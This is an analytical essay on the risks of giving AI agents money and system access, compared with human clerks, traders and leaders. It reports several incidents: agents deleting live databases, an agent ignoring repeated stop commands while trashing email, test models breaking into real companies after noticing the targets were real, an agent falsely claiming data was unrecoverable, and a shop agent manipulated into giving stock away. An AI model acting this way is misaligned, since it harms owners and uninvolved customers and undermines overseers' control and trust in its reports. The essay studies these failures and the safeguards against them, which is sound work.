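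*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree too much depends on how we expect independent models to behave. Two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than chance predicts, even if neither influences the other. For AI agents working in shops, the natural comparison is with human clerks. A forged bank letter good enough to deceive anyone would also deceive a thousand clerks in a thousand shops. The agents do worse only on letters that some clerks would have doubted, and a clerk with doubts could have called the bank and had it warn the other shops.

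## Cases involving money

People with very large accounts sometimes make the same small mistakes as clerks. On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London typed a number into the wrong box, and within 15 minutes the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake.

### A typing error at Citigroup

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) investigated, and its *Final Notice* (2024) traces the order through the bank's systems almost minute by minute. A client had asked to sell futures on a world share index, and the trader meant to offset part of the bank's resulting risk by selling a $58 million basket of European shares. The order screen had separate boxes for the basket's value and the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system prepared orders for 349 stocks worth $444 billion in total.

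The trader checked the size before going ahead. One field on the screen normally multiplied the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was down that morning, so the system used −1 as the price. The field therefore displayed −58,000,000, which looked right to someone expecting 58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were "soft", so the trader could override them all with one click, and did. One soft limit covered any basket above $100 million, but because the system had no price, the warning stated only that the system could not find the basket's value. A last box showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

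Hard limits, which no trader can override, had already stopped more than half of the basket, and further controls stopped most of the rest.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader intended | | $58 million |
| Basket the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard limits | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
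| Sent to a trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still open when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the whole day, and its slowness probably saved Citigroup more money than any alert. In just under 14 minutes it sold less than 1 percent of what it had received. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4 percent within five minutes. The desk monitoring the bank's own orders that morning, covering for colleagues on leave, phoned around the firm and read news services to find out why the market was falling. Another team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader found the mistake by looking at the bank's risk figures, which showed a fast-growing bet against European shares.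 Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200, and Britain's banking supervisor, the PRA, fined it another £33,880,000 (*Final Notice*, 2024).

The hard limits applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares, so a basket of 349 orders could in principle have reached $698 billion without exceeding the $2 billion limit on any of them. Citigroup's New York desk had also had a hard limit on the whole basket since 2013, which was $4 billion by 2022. The FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have cancelled the trader's entire basket. But it would still have allowed a basket 60 times larger than the trader intended, and a much lower limit would have blocked some baskets that clients wanted.

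Someone trading from home can also type a sum of money into the box for the number of shares, but the broker would normally reject the order because the account holds too little to cover it. The trader behaved much as most people do at a screen, glancing at the expected number and clicking past a long list of warnings. An AI agent that learned from traders might well learn to click past warnings too.

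### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of old software, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). No one at the firm had placed a mistaken order. Knight settled for $12 million, according to NYU's database of enforcement cases, without admitting or denying the findings.

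Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock exchanges. One of its functions, which the firm stopped using in 2003, counted the shares traded for each customer and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old function. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers, and nobody noticed that the eighth didn't have it. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on the old function. When orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server, the old function began trading for each customer, with nothing to stop it when the order was complete.

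In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. A broker making one trade a minute, 2,000 hours a year, would need 33 years to make 4 million trades.

Knight's staff had chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, the firm's systems sent them 97 automatic emails that named the old function, but staff generally didn't read such messages. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. Senior staff watched the total climb on a monitoring screen that did not show the limits. The engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which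 activated the old function there too. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its engineers no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight's loss came to about 7 percent of its unwanted positions. If an automatic control had stopped trading when positions reached $2 million, a loss of the same percentage would have been about $140,000. The control might sometimes have halted legitimate business too, because the account held shares from several sources.

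None of the 212 customers could have caused this from an ordinary account, because it required a direct connection to the exchanges and a machine making well over a thousand trades a second. The program also did not behave like a person. A human broker stops buying after filling a customer's order for 500 shares, and a program that imitated brokers well would probably stop too, so humanlike behavior would have been a protection here.

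### A generous shopkeeper

The AI agent that ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office lost money partly because it was so eager to please its customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop, which the company set up in 2025 with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems. The agent, an instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on the office chat system. People from Andon Labs filled the shelves and, without telling Claudius, acted as the wholesaler.

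The customers were Anthropic employees, and many of them tried to trick Claudius. It refused to sell sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances, but employees talked it into giving them many discount codes and several free items, including a tungsten cube. When metal cubes became popular in the office, it quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25 percent off when they made up 99 percent of its customers. Claudius agreed that this was a good point and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a time it also told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

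In *Project Vend*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes the instructions given to the agent, Claudius, including a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The balance limited the loss, and the shop was only a small refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for payments. Any employee with the key to the refrigerator could have given away as much. But Anthropic judged that Claudius did worse than a human manager would, and suspected that its training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. If so, the shop lost money because the agent agreed to requests more readily than most shopkeepers do.

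Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported a second phase in December, in which Claudius ran on newer models and could always see what it had paid for its stock. Anthropic still gave it no means of paying suppliers, so a person had to check each purchase. Claudius also had a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and free items by half, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but granted about eight times as many. Anthropic attributed this to the two agents having the same underlying model and therefore many of the same blind spots. Requiring Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them helped more than adding the manager.

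The shop began to make money, but people could still fool it. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions for delivery in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* reports that Anthropic also let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the agent in their newsroom, where they manipulated it into giving away its entire stock.

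A retailer with more stock would lose far more from the same discounts. The figures below are a calculation, not results from Project Vend. They assume that each business marks up its goods by 50 percent, sells all of them, and lets an agent give every customer the 25 percent discount that Claudius offered Anthropic's staff.

| | Office shop | Single store | Retail chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the stock | $1,000 | $100,000 | $50 million |
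| Sales at full price | $1,500 | $150,000 | $75 million |
| Discounts | $375 | $37,500 | $18.75 million |
| Profit left, before rent and wages | $125 | $12,500 | $6.25 million |
| Loss if the agent gave all the stock away | $1,000 | $100,000 | $50 million |

The discount takes three quarters of the profit in each case, and most stores could not pay their rent and wages from what remains. The chain might do better than the table shows, because its customers wouldn't have the agent on their office chat all day and its accounts department would probably notice. It could also do worse, since people would have good reason to share online a code that takes a quarter off $75 million of goods.

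Andon Labs has since given an agent a budget about the size of the single store's. SFist (2026) reported in April that the company had signed a three-year lease in San Francisco, given an agent called Luna a corporate credit card, and told it to open a shop, spend less than $100,000 and make a profit. Luna got the shop ready for opening day but failed to schedule any staff. In Stockholm, an agent running a café for Andon Labs ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for its fresh sandwiches. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, adds that the baristas put its odder purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

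Anyone with a company card could have made these mistakes, and they cost little. But the agents' authority is growing quickly. Claudius once offered an employee $10 an hour to guard its refrigerator, though it had no power to hire anyone. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026, the agent in charge of an Andon Labs café could advertise for a barista, interview applicants by phone and offer one of them the job without a person making any of the decisions. An agent that hires too many people commits its owner to paying wages that a spending limit on its card might not restrict.

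### Truth Terminal's words and Andy Ayrey's wallet

Some agents affect money only through what they write. Truth Terminal is a language model that posts on the social network X, and its posts helped drive up the price of a cryptocurrency token. According to BeInCrypto, its creator, Andy Ayrey, set two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus talking to each other endlessly in March 2024. By June he had used their conversation to develop Truth Terminal. Arkham (2024), a company that analyzes cryptocurrency transactions, reports that the investor Marc Andreessen sent Truth Terminal $50,000 in bitcoin that July.

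The model kept posting about an invented religion based on a vulgar internet picture. That October, a token called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, appeared. According to a fund manager quoted by Unchained, who owned some GOAT, none of Ayrey, Andreessen or the model had created it. Truth Terminal promoted it, and within four days all the tokens together were worth $150 million, according to Coinlive. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, put the value of GOAT in Truth Terminal's own wallet at more than $1 million.

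It is less clear whether the model ever controlled this money. Arkham describes the model creating a wallet and posting the address, and treats it as close to an independent economic actor. But IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* quotes a post in which Ayrey wrote that he managed the wallet himself and would transfer it to a trust or similar body. The article adds that the model could only produce text and could not trade. On Ayrey's account, the model chose which token to praise, and strangers decided to buy it. Ayrey was in a position to know, but he also owned 1.25 million GOAT and so had an interest in how people saw the project.

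After a typing error in one of the model's posts, some buyers suspected that a human ran the account, and GOAT lost half its value in a day. Ayrey explained the error as a limitation of the model, and the price partly recovered. No limit on the wallet could have prevented the buyers' losses, because the money was their own.

Anyone with an X account can praise a crypto token, but most people who do so have few readers. Truth Terminal came to have more than 100,000 followers. Its access was this audience, which, unlike a bank balance, set no limit on the possible loss.

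### Payments that nobody can reverse

Ayrey could keep Truth Terminal's tokens where they were because he held the wallet. Marino and Juels compare an agent that holds its own wallet with one that has access to a bank account. A bank can stop a suspicious payment, freeze the account and often reverse an error, and a government can order it to do so. A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin has no bank. Thousands of computers each keep a copy of the list of payments, called a blockchain, and once enough of them have accepted a payment, nobody can delete it. Anyone with an account's secret key can spend from it, and the account has no name attached.

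Bitcoin payments cannot be reversed, which removes one of the easiest protections against an agent's mistakes. In the earlier payment calculation, a company that reported an error within a day got back 95 percent of the money. If the agent had paid in bitcoin, the company would have recovered nothing, even by reporting the error immediately, unless the recipient chose to return the money.

A mistake can last longer when it involves a *smart contract*, a program stored on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out according to its own rules. Usually its creator can't alter it. Marino and Juels imagine an agent whose owner tells it to increase its holdings, and which then sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The contract could go on taking money from new victims even if the owner shut the agent down. A contract could also offer a reward for a crime and pay it automatically, so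 the criminal would not need to trust whoever offered it.

People can do all of this already, and criminals have long used cryptocurrency for the same reasons. Marino and Juels write that an agent adds to the danger because it may be hard to trace and there may be nobody to prosecute. They argue a position rather than present measurements, and they concede that the payments are not always final. Exchanges where people swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money can check identities and block accounts. The companies behind *stablecoins*, tokens designed to keep a steady value, can freeze funds. Ethereum, another large blockchain, has reversed transactions at least once. These exceptions would do little for an ordinary user who sent tokens to the wrong person.

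### A gift of $450,000

In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Nik Pash, an OpenAI engineer writing as pashpashpash, describes what happened to him in February 2026. Pash had given an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde $50,000 in cryptocurrency, an account on X and access to trading software, and told it to enjoy itself. Strangers soon created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5 percent of all the tokens and a fee on every trade. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token, sending it to someone who was begging online, and then mocking that person in public.

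The agent's software crashed because a tool's name exceeded the 200-character limit. Pash had to start a new session, which erased what the agent had learned in conversation, so he told it to read its old messages. From these it relearned its habit of giving money away, but not that it already held about 52 million tokens. When a stranger asked for about $320 to treat his uncle's tetanus, the agent bought roughly that amount of the token and then checked its balance. It mistook the whole balance for what it had just bought and sent him all of it.

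The loss was smaller than it looked. Pash valued the tokens at about $450,000, but Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) reports that the recipient sold some of them for about $40,000. The token's price rose by about 32 percent as news of the mistake spread. The agent received fees from the extra trading, and Pash writes that its wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of the day.

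Accounts of the cause differ. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, attributes the transfer to a misunderstood request, while observers cited by Whale Alert suspected a misplaced decimal point. Pash, who could read the agent's records, gives the most detailed explanation. But the transfer also brought him a lot of attention, and *AI bot’s tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile to X* mentions speculation that somebody staged it to promote the token. The blockchain's public record confirms the transfer but doesn't show why the agent made it.

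A person could also empty an account by mistake, but few people would forget that they owned $450,000, and most would wonder why $300 had bought so many tokens. The agent accurately copied its earlier generosity from the old messages but lacked the one fact that had kept the gifts small. A bank might also have held a transfer that large until somebody confirmed it. Here nothing stopped the payment, and the loss ended because the agent had no more of the tokens to send.

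Marino and Juels recommend spending limits, a second signature and human approval for unusual transfers, and stress that many of these safeguards must be in place before an agent gets access to the money. Pash might have thought he could lose at most the $50,000 he had put in. The agent lost about nine times that much because strangers had added to its wallet without asking him. A limit of $1,000 on each transfer would have blocked the gift however much the wallet held, as long as the software could tell what the tokens were worth. Citigroup's $100 million warning had no price to work with on the morning of the bank's error.

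## Cases involving tools and computer systems

A lost payment is an exact amount, and a bank can sometimes return it. Damage to a computer system is harder to measure because other people's work depends on the system, and a deleted file can be restored only if somebody kept a copy.

### One mistyped command at Amazon

Amazon's S3 (Simple Storage Service) stores files for other companies' websites and apps. On 28 February 2017, a member of the S3 team was trying to find out why its billing system was running slowly. According to the *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the employee was authorized to do this work and was following established instructions. At 9:37 a.m. the employee ran a command meant to take a small number of servers out of service, but one of the inputs was wrong, and the command removed many more.

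The extra servers supported two other parts of S3. One was the index of where every file in the Northern Virginia region was stored, and the other chose where to put new files. Without the index, S3 could not fetch, list, store or delete anything. Both parts needed a complete restart, which Amazon had not done in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously since then. Customers could read their files again at 12:26 p.m., and everything worked by 1:54 p.m., four hours and 17 minutes after the command. Amazon's status page also relied on S3, so for the first two hours staff could not update the status of individual services and used Twitter instead.

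eWeek's *AWS's S3 Facility Hit by Outage, Many Services Disrupted* (2017) named Slack, Bitbucket and SendGrid among the services in trouble, though none of those companies had done anything wrong. A customer who mistyped a similar command could have removed only the customer's own files or servers.

No check stopped the command. Amazon later changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and blocks any removal that would take a part of S3 below the minimum capacity it needs. Staff could still remove servers, because they need to do so to maintain the system.

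### Agents that reached the live database

Software teams usually keep the *production* system, which customers use, separate from a development or *staging* copy, where mistakes don't affect customers. Several AI agents have done serious damage because someone thought the agents were working on the copy.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app on Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code on request. After nine days the agent deleted the app's database, which according to SaaStr held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Replit then used one database for both testing and live data. Lemkin's team had not realized this, so the agent's experiments ran on the live records.

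Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. SaaStr counts eleven all-caps warnings to the agent. But the warnings did not remove any of the agent's permissions, and SaaStr writes that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. When some of the agent's database queries came back empty, it ran commands that destroyed the records.

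SFist (2025) quotes the agent's later admission that it had "panicked". The word is poor evidence of what went on inside the model, because a language model writes explanations the same way it writes anything else, and a junior developer in trouble might well have used the same word. The agent also falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a way to undo database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on this. SaaStr recovered its data but says the false claim nearly stopped it from doing so. Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive announced that the agent would work by default on a separate development database.

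Lemkin, unlike the app's users, could have deleted its database himself, because he owned the app. Owners sometimes run the wrong command, but few people would have kept making changes after eleven warnings, so an AI that imitated a hired developer well would probably have done better. Even this agent would have destroyed only test data if it had been working on a separate copy of the database.

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, was working on a task in the staging copy when it sent Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, one request that deleted the disk holding the database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed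 Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds and erased the backups too, because Railway kept them on the same disk.

The agent used a token, which works like a password for programs. PocketOS had created it for routine work on web domains without knowing that it could also delete disks. Such excess permissions are common in company accounts. People who delete a disk on Railway's website have to confirm the deletion and then have 48 hours to change their minds. Programs can bypass the website by sending requests through an interface called an API. Tom's Hardware quotes Railway's admission that deletions through the API took effect immediately and could not be undone. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, notes that agents tend to work through the API. Even with the same permissions as a person, an agent could therefore delete a disk without giving its owner the 48 hours that the website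 allows for reversing a mistake.

*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports 30 hours of chaos at PocketOS. Railway recovered the data and extended its 48-hour delay to API deletions. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model's decision. He was an angry customer, but Railway's change supports his complaint about the missing delay. The model still made a bad decision, since most engineers would check what a disk contained before deleting it.

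Alexey Grigorev had lost a database in a similar way two months earlier. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he describes how the AI agent Claude Code wiped out his online course platform by running a command in Terraform, a tool for creating and removing cloud systems. Fortune (2026) traces the error to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the software unable to distinguish the real site from duplicates that were safe to delete. The AI Incident Database reports that the automatic snapshots were also deleted, which endangered two and a half years of data, and that Amazon later restored one. Grigorev could have run the same command himself, and the tool would have misled him too on that laptop.

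### The same mistake by a junior employee

Suppose a junior employee in his first week at a company like PocketOS makes the same mistake as the agent and asks Railway to delete the wrong disk. The result depends on which account he uses. Only the third row of this table describes a real event.

| Who asks for the deletion | Result |
|---|---|
| Junior employee whose account covers only the staging copy | Railway refuses, and nothing is lost |
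| Junior employee with rights to the live system, using the website | Railway asks for confirmation and waits 48 hours |
| Agent with the broad token, April 2026 | The database and its backups disappear in nine seconds |
| Agent with the same token, after Railway's change | Railway waits 48 hours |

The employee in the first row is no more careful than the agent, but his deletion fails with an error message. He may ask a colleague why and learn what he nearly did. Companies give new staff accounts with limited permissions because they don't yet trust their judgment and because a newcomer can't know which systems customers depend on. An agent that starts each task without a memory of the last one is in some ways like a new employee, however long it has been in use.

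An agent with the junior employee's account would lose some speed, but with Railway's delay, someone who really wants a disk deleted only has to wait two days and perhaps pay a small storage bill.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Some of the damage requires no special access. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend, let an agent called OpenClaw sort her email. This gave the agent no more power than ordinary users have over their own inboxes, including the power to empty them.

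Yue had tested the agent for weeks on a small inbox, where it suggested what to delete and waited for her approval. When she moved it to her real inbox, which was much larger, she told it "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A language model can take in only so much text at once, so when a session grows too long, the agent's software replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called *compaction*. Yue says her instruction got lost in this step.

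OpenClaw then began moving old mail to the trash in bulk. Yue, who was following on her phone, asked at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop. It continued until she ran to the computer it was working on and shut down its processes. By then it had removed hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

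The cause is not quite certain. Yue had also deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but said she might have missed one. If compaction was the cause, the agent's weeks of good behavior in the test inbox were no evidence of how it would behave in the real one, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. She called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident.

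A human assistant might also have forgotten the instruction, but she would have stopped when Yue told her to, and the agent did not. The damage stayed small because the agent could reach only one inbox. If Yue had been an email administrator and had given the agent her administrator account, her colleagues could have lost their mail from the same mistake.

### Tests that reached real companies

AI developers test how well their models can break into computers, partly to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. In one common test, the model gets a fictional story and has to find a piece of secret text hidden on another machine. The target is supposed to be imaginary and have no connection to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that some tests had been connected to the internet. The company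 had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations, three in total. It blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that helped run the tests.

Nolan (2026) reported the next day that the models "broke out" of an isolated environment. Anthropic says the environment was not isolated, because the connection was open and neither company knew. It contrasts this with an incident that same month in which OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test through a previously unknown software flaw and then accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

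Anthropic had told all of its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where they could look for the secret. Three models took part in the break-ins, and each responded differently to evidence that contradicted what it had been told.

In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, it had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one and broke in. It took passwords and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually recognized that the system was real but did not stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

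Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site where programmers get code, expecting the fictional company to install it. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The model used login details from one of them, which belonged to a security company, to get further into the security company's network. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, and it did not return to the question.

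An internal research model scanned about 9,000 systems and broke into one company's application. Later it noticed that the system belonged to an account unrelated to the test, concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

Only this last model stopped itself. Automatic security checks at the public site removed Mythos 5's software. Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations when it published its report, and neither had noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic halted all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it began the review. The incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so a reviewer who read 1,000 random runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding one.

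The same steps would have harmed nobody if the tests had been sealed off, so in that sense the harm came from the connection to real systems. A man hired to practise burglary on a film set, but driven by mistake to a real street, would break real locks while doing what he had agreed to do. If he found a family's dinner on the table, though, he would probably stop and phone whoever hired him. In four runs, Opus 4.7 found comparable evidence that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 tried several ways to get money for a phone number it wanted for an email account, and Anthropic writes that having to go to such lengths would probably have shown a human participant that the site was real. The false briefing explains why the models started, but it is a weaker excuse for continuing.

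Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but it also published the details that count against it. It said it was arranging a review by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI. It also warns against reading too much into its newest model's better conduct, because three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

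A person could have done this too. The models had an internet connection, which most homes have, and Anthropic says they used basic techniques. Many people have the skill to break into a poorly protected company but don't, because it would be a crime and would hurt somebody. The models were briefed that there was nobody to hurt, which removed both reasons. They also ran without the filters that Anthropic puts on its released products, which it says would have blocked these attacks.

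### A hypothetical claim sent to one customer and to a million

Messages can do harm without anyone breaking into a computer system, and the amount of harm depends on how many people receive them. The following example and its figures are invented.

A customer asks a shop clerk whether he can leave an electric heater on overnight. The manual advises against it, but she hasn't read it. To reassure him, she says, "Of course, I do it all the time," though she has never owned one. Suppose that one customer in ten acts on such an answer, and that each one who does has a 1 in 50,000 chance of a fire that winter. The clerk's white lie then has a 1 in 500,000 chance of causing a fire.

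An AI agent that learned from shop clerks is as ready as they are to reassure people, and its shop has given it the customer mailing list. Several customers have asked about heaters, so the agent includes its reassuring answer in a winter newsletter to a million people. About 100,000 of them act on it. On average, two of those have a fire, and the chance of at least one fire is about 86 percent.

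The clerk could not have caused this, because she was talking to one customer. If a million customers each asked a different clerk, and one clerk in 20 gave the careless answer, those answers would cause 0.1 fires on average. An agent with a 1 in 20 chance of putting the claim in its newsletter would cause the same number on average, but the harm would come all at once, as with the thousand shops that ran one model. Nineteen times out of 20 it would cause no fires. The other time it would cause about two, and the shop would have a million customers with the false claim in writing.

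If the clerk learns she was wrong, she can phone her customer. The agent can use the list to send a correction to all million people in a few minutes. But if only half of those who trusted the first message read the correction, the expected number of fires is still about one.

The shop would do better to send the newsletter to 1,000 people first and wait a day. If one customer in 300 knows what the manual advises and would write in, there is about a 96 percent chance that at least one of the 1,000 will. At that rate, a single customer would almost never correct the clerk. The trial protects the other 999,000 only if somebody at the shop reads the replies before the agent sends the rest.

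### Backups, delays and the people affected

Deleted data can often be restored, unlike a newsletter that has been sent. A backup limits the loss to whatever changed after it was made, as long as the same mistake can't delete the backup too. Grigorev's automatic snapshots and PocketOS's backups were both deleted along with the original data. PocketOS's newest remaining copy was three months old. If a rental company takes 40 bookings a day, a copy that old would be missing about 3,600 bookings, while a nightly backup would be missing 20 on average.

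Both victims got their data back because the hosting company had another copy that their accounts could not delete. Such rescues depend on how the data disappeared. In a Railway forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer running a children's science education business asked for the help that PocketOS had received. This customer had erased the contents of a database without deleting the disk it was on. The reply called the cases "two very different scenarios", since Railway's snapshots guard against the deletion of disks, though the loss to the business was much the same.

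Replit now automatically takes snapshots of the code, the conversation and any connected databases while its agent works, according to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*.

Delays help when somebody notices the mistake in time. According to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*, deleted Gmail messages stay in the trash for 30 days, and an organization's administrators then have 25 more days to restore them. OpenClaw moved Yue's mail to the trash, so she probably had weeks to recover it. Crane knew about his missing database within minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have been enough. The same delay would not have helped the organizations that Claude broke into, which didn't notice for days or months. Changing a stolen password doesn't undo the exposure of customer records that someone has already read.

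People outside the company may be worse off even after the data is restored. Crane writes that some of his customers cannot operate without PocketOS. A rental company that loses its reservations for 30 hours may have to turn away travelers who booked weeks ago, and it does not get their business back when the database is restored.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, similarly note that an engineer can restore code files to an earlier state, but a message the agent sent stays public. They examined 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers, and recorded which controls each one clearly described. Forty described how the agent's access to tools was managed, and 37 described records of what it did. Only six showed where a person could step in before an action took effect. Two described how to repair the damage afterwards, and one described how somebody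 affected could challenge what the agent had done.

Companies may have controls that they don't publish, so these figures can't show how many agents lack them. Shi and DiFranzo also chose documents with plenty of technical detail rather than a random sample. The gap matters most to people who never chose to use the agent. A traveler whose rental car booking disappears has no account with PocketOS, Cursor or Railway, and she may never learn that an agent was involved. Railway's 48-hour delay lets PocketOS undo the deletion, but the traveler still has nobody to contact about her car.

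## Whether behavior changes when people or AI agents gain access

The calculations about wrong payments and false safety claims assumed that an agent with more access behaves as the clerk did with less. But people may behave differently once they are in charge, and an AI that imitates them accurately would then change too.

### Leaders with more followers and more choices

Experiments that assign power at random avoid the selection effects that make the records of treasurers and rulers hard to interpret. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) randomly chose 162 of 478 students at a Swiss business school to be leaders. Each leader decided once, anonymously, how to divide money with one or three followers, who sat in the same room and had no say.

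If a leader with one follower changed nothing, the leader got 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 points while the follower lost 60. Some leaders also had a fourth option, in which they gained 150 points and the follower lost 180. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader chose an option that enriched the leader and left the group with less.

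| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

In Bendahan and colleagues' experiment, having more followers and having more options each made leaders more likely to choose selfishly. But the followers' total loss was always 60 points for every 50 the leader gained, so with three followers each lost only 20. Some leaders may have found it easier to take a little from three people than a lot from one. The fourth option also gave the leader three times as much as the other selfish option, so it increased the temptation as well as the leader's freedom. Someone who gets control of a company's main account also has more to take, and the loss is spread over more people.

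In a second experiment, 168 leaders made 15 decisions each. Beforehand, the students voted on what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3 percent endorsed the selfish option. Everyone learned the result. After five rounds, 72 randomly chosen leaders got two more followers, and after ten rounds they also got the more lucrative selfish option. Their estimated chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 percent to 25 percent and then to 39 percent. For the other leaders, it stayed at about 14 percent.

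Most of the leaders had voted against the selfish option. Of these, 47 percent of those without extra power never chose it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 percent of those with extra power. So even without extra power, more than half of them chose it at least once in those rounds.

Leaders who scored high for honesty on a personality questionnaire made fewer selfish choices at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of extra power. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, however, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, found that feeling powerful went with more selfish behavior in people for whom being moral mattered little to their sense of who they were, and with less selfish behavior in people for whom it mattered a lot.

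If DeCelles and colleagues are right, power magnifies differences between people that their conduct at a till would not reveal.

The leaders in the Swiss experiments also kept what they took. An AI agent that issues refunds has no personal use for the money, so it lacks the most obvious temptation. But if it has learned to write as a tempted person would, it might still act like one.

### Which results have held up

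A later paid experiment, *Does Power Corrupt the Mind?* (2019), varied the number of followers and the leaders' freedom over the payments, as Bendahan and colleagues had. Leaders with more followers relied less on moral principles in their reasoning, and leaders with more freedom behaved more selfishly. This supports the finding that extra options lead to more selfish choices.

The evidence on character is less settled. Bendahan and colleagues measured honesty with a questionnaire, while DeCelles and colleagues measured moral identity, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. Still, a company could not safely rely on either measure to screen people. In the second Swiss experiment, extra power had a larger effect on leaders with more testosterone in their saliva. That result comes from a single sample of 168 leaders, and it is less reliable than the main effect because it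 depends on the combination of power and testosterone.

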